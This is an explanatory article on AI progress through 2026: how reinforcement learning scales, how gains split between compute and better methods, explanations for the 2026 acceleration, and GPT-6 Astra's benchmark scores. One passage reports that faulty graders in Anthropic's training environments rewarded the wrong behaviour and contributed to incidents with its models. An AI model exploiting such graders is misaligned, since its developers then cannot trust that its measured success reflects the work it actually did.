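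### How training on checkable tasks works

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check, such as fixing a software bug that a set of tests can detect. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader might score each correct attempt 1 and each wrong one 0. In a common version of the method, the training software then subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. It makes the tokens of above-average attempts slightly more likely and those of below-average attempts slightly less likely.

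Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task and gets 4 right. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The model learns from these differences without being shown a solution. But if all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

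According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI began training its models this way around 2023 or 2024, and also fine-tuned them on high-quality data. The first resulting models were o1-preview and o1. OpenAI says it trained this series, which includes o3, with large-scale reinforcement learning on "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Reinforcement learning gave developers a second way to use compute because it doesn't use up human-written text. With 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, a problem a few lines long yields 160,000 tokens of training material. The scarce inputs are good tasks and reliable graders. Returns on further pretraining also looked poor by then, which Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives as a motive for the shift to reinforcement learning.

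### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. The methods were also cheap to scale up while post-training was still small.

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

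The total falls by a factor of about nine. Post-training costs $2 million in both rows, so the saving in this example comes entirely from a better method. Spending more on post-training could improve the model further.

These numbers are very rough. Epoch derived the tenfold saving from limited data, and the size of the saving depends on the benchmark. The $200 million is a placeholder, well below what Epoch thought GPT-4.5 had cost. The example also leaves out experiments. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

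OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but a larger model needs more compute for every token, both in the final training run and in the experiments before it. OpenAI would also have needed more tasks, and it was short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

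GPT-5's training compute was less unusual than its name suggests. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

### GPT-4o against o3

The clearest evidence that post-training is powerful comes from models with almost the same pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Jared Kaplan used in his reply to OpenAI. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

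| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models' losses differ by at most 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The choice of index makes little difference for the reasoning models, since Epoch AI's own version gives o1 about 143 and o3 about 147.

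Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 22-point difference. OpenAI also used better examples for fine-tuning, and o3 reasons at length on each benchmark question while GPT-4o answers almost immediately. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of more post-training, better post-training and more inference compute.

A broader comparison suggests that the gains have continued since o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on the same text, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its own release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained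 by the best open-weight models.

All 19 models were already reasoning models, so Ivanov's result does not include the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. The result may overstate what open developers achieved with their own reinforcement learning, because some of them train on answers written by stronger closed models. Ivanov is also unsure whether it applies to closed models.

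### Whether returns to reinforcement learning diminish

Researchers have started to fit scaling laws to reinforcement learning, as others did for pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the share of tasks a model solves instead of its loss. Every 100 training steps, the researchers had the model attempt 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, 16 times each. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

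R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the model nears the ceiling.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most developers stop training long before the ceiling becomes visible. Several research teams therefore use a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Both laws fitted the paper's training runs almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute of the fitted runs, but less reliable for coding and planning.

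The two laws give nearly the same result when extrapolated to twice the compute. The table shows a hypothetical model with a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, B = 1 and a midpoint at 10,000 chip-hours. The straight line has the same slope as the S-curve at that midpoint.

| Compute for reinforcement learning (chip-hours) | Pass rate on the S-curve | Pass rate on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
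| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 86% |

A developer who had tested only up to 20,000 chip-hours could not know whether a hundredfold increase would add 20 points or 46. The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks. But the ceiling applies to one model on one kind of task, so a developer who reaches it can switch to harder tasks or start again from a better base model. Pachocki presumably expects the base model to matter a great deal, because in *Perplexity and Intelligence* he describes the later methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates.

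Toby Ord is more pessimistic. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares how OpenAI's reasoning models improved with more reinforcement learning and with more inference. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale*, an essay version of the argument, extends the comparison to pretraining. Earlier estimates, one of them from experiments with the board game Hex, suggest that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about 100 times as much training compute, which is the increase between one GPT generation and the next. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, so matching that gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

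Ord calls the millionfold figure an educated guess, and it comes from multiplying rates from very different systems. It is also the increase in compute needed to get a whole generation's improvement from reinforcement learning alone, which no developer has to do.

Ord thinks this is partly because a grader's verdict contains little information. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, and only when both are equally likely. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he considers tasks at the limit of current ability, which might take a million tokens per attempt. On such tasks, the model receives less than one bit per million tokens, whereas pretraining provides information with every token. Ord estimates that RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

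That ratio cannot by itself explain poor scaling. If every bit takes a million times as much compute, the whole curve of ability against compute shifts right on a logarithmic axis but gets no flatter. Ord has accepted this point. The curve flattens only if the compute needed per bit rises during training, which happens when attempts get longer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, so each verdict was spread over about 18 times as many tokens. Bits also differ in value, because much of what a model learns from web text has nothing to do with solving problems, while a grader's verdict is always about whether the solution worked.

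### The limit once post-training is no longer small

Reinforcement learning would become much more expensive once it used as much compute as pretraining, even if it continued to scale as well as before. The table keeps pretraining at 100 units and multiplies post-training by ten from one row to the next.

| Post-training compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
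| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first hundredfold increase in post-training compute only doubles total training compute, but the second multiplies it by 50. If ability rises with the logarithm of post-training compute, both increases bring the same gain. The rapid progress of the first reasoning models was therefore partly a one-time benefit of starting with almost no post-training compute. Epoch used this reasoning to forecast that GPT-6 would need a larger training run.

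The period when reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up may have been short. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post from 2025, argues that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in compute in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. It predicts that the lasting effect will be a jump equal to less than a year of progress on the longer-term trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from February 2026, predicts that the rapid growth of reinforcement learning will probably not last much more than another year. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 comes from the same boost that OpenAI got a year earlier, which would make it a one-time gain too.

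Evidence from 2026 on the size of post-training is indirect. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 1e26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that he later confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. For these models, pretraining and post-training together therefore used less than five times GPT-4's training compute. An even split would put each under 5e25 FLOP, but the actual split can't be determined from McCandlish's figure. A reply in the same thread also points out that he said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

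The only clue for GPT-6 is Alan Thompson's unofficial timeline. If the whole cluster was used for about six months of pretraining and then at most two months of reinforcement learning, the second stage took up to a quarter of the chip-hours. Its share of the FLOP would be smaller because utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning. This estimate is weak because OpenAI may have run some of the reinforcement learning on other clusters.

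A shortage of reliable graders, as well as of compute, could hold reinforcement learning back. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and grader, and believes that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents with its models. A faulty grader rewards the wrong behaviour, so more compute makes the problem worse. Many valuable tasks also have no simple test of success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much as in mathematics and programming.

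### Longer reasoning and its recurring cost

A trained model can also produce better answers by using more compute on each one. It can write a longer chain of thought, or make many attempts and choose the best. Each tenfold increase in compute then tends to raise accuracy by roughly the same amount.

A simple example shows how such a pattern can arise. Suppose a program can recognise a correct answer, and the model's chance of solving a task in one attempt ranges from near certainty down to one in a million. Suppose also that the tasks are divided equally among the six tenfold ranges between those limits. Ten attempts are usually enough for tasks with a chance above one in ten, and 100 attempts for those above one in a hundred. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore solves about another sixth of the tasks. The gains stop when the remaining tasks are impossible for the model, or when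 nobody can tell which attempt is right.

Developers pay for training once per model, but for reasoning every time someone uses it. Take the $2 million of post-training in Epoch's illustration, and suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent. By Ord's exchange rate, the developer could get the same improvement in two ways:

- 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, for a single payment of $20 billion
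- 100 times as much reasoning, for an extra 99 cents per answer

Longer reasoning is cheaper up to about 20 billion answers. It is far cheaper for a research laboratory with a few thousand hard problems, but a service that answers a billion questions a day would pass the break-even point in three weeks. Such a service would save money by reserving long reasoning for the questions that need it. In practice the choice is less clear-cut, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to use long reasoning well and tends to make their answers longer.

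Ord expects most future gains from reasoning models to require many more tokens per answer, because he thinks the alternative, scaling up reinforcement learning, will soon be impractical. If he is right, diminishing returns will appear mainly in the cost of serving customers rather than the cost of training. Falling prices only partly offset this. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch has measured since 2023, hardware alone will take almost six years to make an answer ten times longer as cheap as today's.

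Longer reasoning also makes customers wait. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes under two minutes, but one of a million tokens takes almost three hours. Running many attempts at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost, and it helps less when each step depends on the one before.

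## How much of the gain comes from scale and how much from better methods

According to the best-known estimate, the compute needed to pretrain a language model of a given quality fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Developers meanwhile increased the compute of their largest runs about fourfold a year. By these figures, better methods account for roughly 40% of the progress in pretraining and scale for 60%. Later research found that many methods achieve little except in large training runs, which makes this split harder to interpret.

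### Effective compute

GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5, but this doesn't show that its larger training run made it better, because OpenAI had also done another year of research on data, model design and reinforcement learning. Earlier comparisons have the same problem. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study of acceleration sped up when reasoning models appeared, but developers had started using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute in the same few months. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up.

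Effective compute measures scale and methods in the same unit, the compute that older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. Suppose a developer trains a new model on four times as many chips as the last one, for the same length of time, with methods that need only a third of the compute to reach a given loss. The new model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of the old one. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are a natural way to divide the credit. Scale gets log 4 / log 12, or 56%, and methods get the remaining 44%. "Methods" here includes better training data, model designs and training procedures.

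Better methods also cost money, because researchers find them by running experiments that use compute. In 2024, about nine tenths of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute went to things other than final training runs. A developer that relies on better methods instead of larger training runs may therefore still have to pay for compute to make progress.

### Estimates of yearly progress

Researchers usually estimate progress in methods by fitting a formula to many published models, with one term for compute and another for time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) did this for image recognition. Epoch's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adapted a scaling law so that each parameter and token of text could become more effective over time. By its central estimate, better pretraining methods alone took 8.4 months to double effective compute, and the 95% range ran from 4.5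 months to 14.3.

This approach measures the contribution of better methods indirectly, as the part of the gain that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the way economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the estimate of compute also distorts the estimate for methods. If a company used twice as much compute as analysts assumed, the analysts would credit the effect of the extra compute to better methods.

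Patel and Han collected a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. They could, for example, use a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

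| Estimate | Design | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Compute needed to match AlexNet, an image model from 2012 | 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Formula fitted to published image models | 2.5 times (1.4 to 10) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Scaling law fitted to published language models | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
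| Patel and Han | Recipes and datasets combined in small training runs | 1.9 times |

Patel and Han's rate is near the bottom of Epoch's range. Their runs used one two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the rate may be higher for frontier models. Patel and Han also had no access to the leading companies' unpublished methods.

Individual developers can be far from the average in efficiency. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic plotted loss against training FLOP for its own models and the best open-weight base models. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. At Epoch's rate, a 50-fold gain would take almost four years. Magic's advantage also varied with the text used to measure it, so there is no single ratio of effective compute even between two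 known models. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Magic's recipe was 47 times as efficient on private code but only 15 times as efficient on mathematical reasoning.

### Methods that only work at scale

GPT-4 reportedly uses a design called mixture of experts, with 16 experts. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how such a design can help more at larger scale. In this example, it might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 1e20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 1e25 FLOP.

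Another of his invented examples shows why this makes the effects of scale and methods harder to separate. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The table gives how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match each model.

| | Trained with 1e25 FLOP | Trained with 3e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 methods | 1e25 | 3e25 |
| 2026 methods | 2.5e25 | 1e26 |

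Effective compute has grown tenfold. If the company had scaled up first and then changed its methods, it would have credited a factor of 3 to scale and 3.3 to methods. If it had changed its methods first, it would have credited a factor of 4 to scale and 2.5 to methods. On a log scale, the methods' share of the gain is 52% in the first order and 40% in the second, and both are valid.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this effect may explain most of the progress that earlier studies credited to a steady stream of new ideas. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so it is easy to confuse the effect of compute with the effect of time when fitting a formula to published models. In the extreme case, all of the paper's estimated 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency would depend on the growth of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute would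 then bring a 5.5-fold gain, and a company that stopped scaling would see no further gain. Patel and Han found large gains at a fixed and very small scale, which rules out that extreme.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of ability. If a model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a new method can either lift the whole line or make it steeper. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 12 with the new one, and both score the same at 1e20 FLOP. At 1e21 FLOP the new method is 2 points ahead, and the old one would need 1.6 times as much compute to match it. At 1e25 FLOP the new method is 10 points ahead, and the old one would need ten times as much. The paper's main estimate of progress assumes that new methods lift the line without making it steeper.

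Davidson thinks that companies compare their methods every few months, when their compute has grown only a little, so their estimates are probably close to correct. The bias should be larger in estimates that cover a decade. He is concerned with whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. Scale-dependent methods make that less likely, but they make larger training runs more attractive. A developer planning its next run will use its newest methods, so the bottom row of the table shows the relevant return in the example, where tripling compute quadruples effective compute. A scaling law fitted to the old methods would have predicted only a tripling.

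### Explanations for the acceleration of 2026

Two kinds of progress have sped up recently, and they may have different causes. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026, while the ability scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss several hypotheses about the change in OpenAI's loss and the data that would help choose between them. The LessWrong user gw thinks they left out the most ordinary one, a backlog at OpenAI. The main explanations proposed so far make different predictions.

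| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released a backlog of research and idle compute | Loss falls quickly until OpenAI has caught up, then more slowly. Companies that never stalled show no such break. |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Companies with strong coding models all speed up, even if their training compute grows no faster than before. |
| Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late | Anthropic's ability scores speed up once, with little change in its loss. |
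| OpenAI trained on more code | Loss falls much faster on code than on other text. |

In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, but its researchers kept improving their methods and its stock of chips grew. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, which it did with the model Spud, it could use the better methods and additional chips in much larger runs. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for a few successively larger ones, perhaps overlapping. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

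A rough calculation suggests that extra compute alone could account for the fall in OpenAI's loss. Nine months at the faster rate would take the loss from, say, 0.88 to 0.76. With Hoffmann's exponent, that requires 6 times as much effective compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.4, 12 times if it is 0.5 and 38 times if it is 0.6. Most leading models before 2026 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while GPT-6 uses 39 times GPT-4's in the 90-day illustration, at least 13 times as much as those earlier models. That would be enough if the floor is 0.5 or below, even if OpenAI's methods had not improved.

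The flat years before 2026 also fit gw's account. If OpenAI matched Epoch's average rate of improvement in methods, by GPT-5.2 it could have trained a model with GPT-4's loss on about a fifteenth of the compute. An almost unchanged loss would then mean that OpenAI had used the more efficient methods to build smaller, cheaper models. It could later have applied the same methods to a large run.

The full backlog of better methods, however, would have been too large to fit a loss of 0.76. At Epoch's rate, better methods would have multiplied effective compute by 38 between GPT-4 and November 2026. Using 39 times as much physical compute brings the total to about 1,500 times GPT-4's effective compute. A loss of 0.76 would then require a floor of about 0.69, but Pachocki expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.70. At least one of the two multipliers is therefore probably too high. OpenAI's methods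 may have improved more slowly than average, or its runs may have been smaller than in the illustration.

Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and shows a less clear break, as we would expect if the backlog was specific to OpenAI. However, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the latest of three unreleased models on Anthropic's chart, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain that, although a larger training run at Anthropic could.

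The main evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

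Larger training runs do not seem to be the main cause of the gains at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) points out that progress there doubled although growth in training compute did not speed up. Sam McCandlish gives an upper bound of 1e26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models, and many used far less, according to 机器之心. Even the upper bound is only 2.8 times Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Better methods, including reinforcement learning, must therefore explain most of the improvement in these models.

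This doesn't settle whether AI found the methods. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration leaves out the chips used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute too. In a model from Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect, so AI's share would be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half.

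OpenAI's own figures are hard to reconcile with a large effect of AI on research speed. According to a company report summarised in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), researchers' use of AI tokens has risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor have risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the speed of research at one company, Grendel1209 would expect a clear effect at the other. Progress could still be faster if researchers are choosing better experiments. Compute may also be limiting how many experiments they can run, as Tadepalli's argument would suggest.

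nostalgebraist doubts that Anthropic's acceleration needs a new explanation at all, since it may be the boost that OpenAI got from reasoning models a year earlier. Nobody credited OpenAI's break to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. If reasoning models caused the first break and AI research assistance the second, one might expect the industry's best scores to have sped up twice, to four times the original rate, but they have not.

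Scale may also explain part of the break in Anthropic's trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit well with a jump at Mythos, which belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The chart has too few models to show which reading is right.

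The explanation based on code has the least support. Ivanov measured open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous set, and their losses on the three were strongly correlated. His main result was also much the same whichever set he used. This makes it less likely that a general improvement on code is misleading, though OpenAI could still have made an unusual choice of data.

### Measurements that would decide

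The chart of loss against training FLOP that Raschka asked for would be the most useful addition to the published data. If OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 lay on a single curve, scale would explain the fall in loss. If the newer models fell below the older models' curve, the gap would show how much the methods had improved. Magic has published such a chart for its own models, using loss per byte so that differences between tokenizers don't matter.

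The chart would still not show whether the new methods depend on scale. To find out, a company would have to fill in the other two cells of the table above. Running old methods at the new scale, by repeating a run like GPT-6's with the methods of 2023, would cost $0.65 billion to $1.3 billion at the rental prices in the illustration. A company could instead extrapolate from smaller runs, but such forecasts can be wrong by more than a factor of ten in compute, which is about as large as the gain from several years of better methods.

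Running new methods at the old scale is much cheaper. On the cluster in the illustration, a run with GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP would take a little over two days and cost about $17 million. OpenAI could compare the resulting loss with GPT-4's on the same code to measure how much its new methods help without extra compute. Comparing it with GPT-6's loss would show how much the larger run added with the methods held constant, which a developer needs to know before paying for the next one. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish this kind of data.

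None of these tests would show whether people or AI systems found the better methods. To show that, a company would have to report its research labour and the compute it used for experiments, both before and after the acceleration. It would also have to report how much faster its methods improved at a fixed training scale, so that larger final runs did not inflate the result.

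## Capability gains that were forecast and those that were measured

Models of GPT-6's generation have done better on tests with definite answers than most forecasters in 2025 expected. They have done less well on work that needs judgement. The size of GPT-6 Astra's own improvement is less clear. On one widely used index, the model was level with its predecessor at launch and six points ahead within a week.

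### What forecasters expected

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI company leaders' hype. His article also estimated what AI models would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts and concluded that his estimates had been too cautious.

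Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the software that lets models work as agents would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. Over the 18 months he reviewed, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

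On 14 January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR predicted how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of the year. About a month later, the researcher wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that these forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

The best-known forecast that proved too fast is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, based on preliminary data. The original figure also depends on the averaging method. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo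 prefer to average over categories first.

Progress has therefore been faster than most experts expected but slower than in the most aggressive well-known scenario. These reviews may exaggerate how wrong the experts were, because forecasts are easiest to score on tests with definite answers, and reinforcement learning also works best on those tests.

Forecasters could not have avoided the problem by predicting pretraining loss instead, because they cannot tell from a loss forecast what a model will be able to do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its loss chart, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

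### GPT-6 Astra's results at launch

OpenAI published dozens of scores with GPT-6 Astra. The table compares some of them with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous frontier model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
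| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

A buyer could conclude from this table that Astra was a major advance or that it was barely an upgrade. Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, scoring 57.2% with tools against 65.0%. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the comparison does not hold the cost of an answer constant.

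The largest gain in the table, on ARC-AGI-3, takes the most care to interpret because the score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. At low reasoning effort the gap was wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

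OpenAI's footnotes mention a special harness only for Astra, so Sol's 7.8% probably came from the standard one. The like-for-like gain would then be about 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the special one is closer to what a customer gets from OpenAI's own products.

ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. It regards the result as a step change but doesn't consider Astra artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that most real problems lack.

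### An index that changed within a week

OpenAI's launch table included two indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models: the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the Coding Agent Index, which combines several coding tests. On the Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, a difference too small to matter. Astra also trailed three Claude models. Yet OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, 2.5 times Sol's current prices.

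On 9 September, six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a very different verdict.

| Index | Sol, launch table | Astra, launch table | Lead | Sol, 9 September | Astra, 9 September | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 | 47 | 53 | 6 |
| Coding Agent Index | 65.1 | 67.0 | 1.9 | 55 | 62 | 7 |

Astra now shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1 on both indices. Sol's score on the Intelligence Index fell by about 14 points. Nobody had suggested that the model had changed, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the index, but its announcement gives no reason. Commenting on such indices, dprkay wrote that some earlier versions had given "clearly silly scores" to new models such as Astra.

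Most of Astra's lead over Sol in the coding scores comes from one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 September, Astra led Sol by 56% to 37% on that test and by 62% to 54% on a test of questions about code, but trailed it by 68% to 72% on DeepSWE. A simple average of the three gives 62 for Astra and about 54 for Sol, which matches the published scores to within rounding. Without Terminal-Bench, the averages would be 65 and 63, a lead of 2 points, which is about the same as in the launch table.

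The higher price per token also overstates the increase in cost per task, because Astra needs fewer tokens. At maximum effort, a task from the Intelligence Index costs $3.26 with Astra, about 60% more than with Sol. A coding task costs $7.09, or 15% more. Fable 5.1 matches Astra's score on the Intelligence Index but costs $7.63 per task. Whether a customer choosing between models in September found Astra expensive therefore depended on the version of the index, since it was good value only on the later one.

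### Why the size of a gain depends on the scale

None of the common measures of capability has a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, so they cannot be used to determine whether a gain is proportional to the extra compute.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a later model can gain at most 2.4 percentage points there, however much better it is at mathematics. One way around this limit is to compare odds, the number of successes for each failure. On Tier 4, Sol solved about 5 problems for each one it failed and Astra solved about 41, an 8.3-fold improvement. On Terminal-Bench Science the odds improved less, 6.3-fold, even though the gain in percentage points was almost three times as large as on Tier 4.

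Odds have their own weakness, which is that a single problem can change them greatly when a score is near 100%. Most of the Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's table are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test has 41 problems and that Astra got one wrong. A second wrong answer would have roughly halved its odds.

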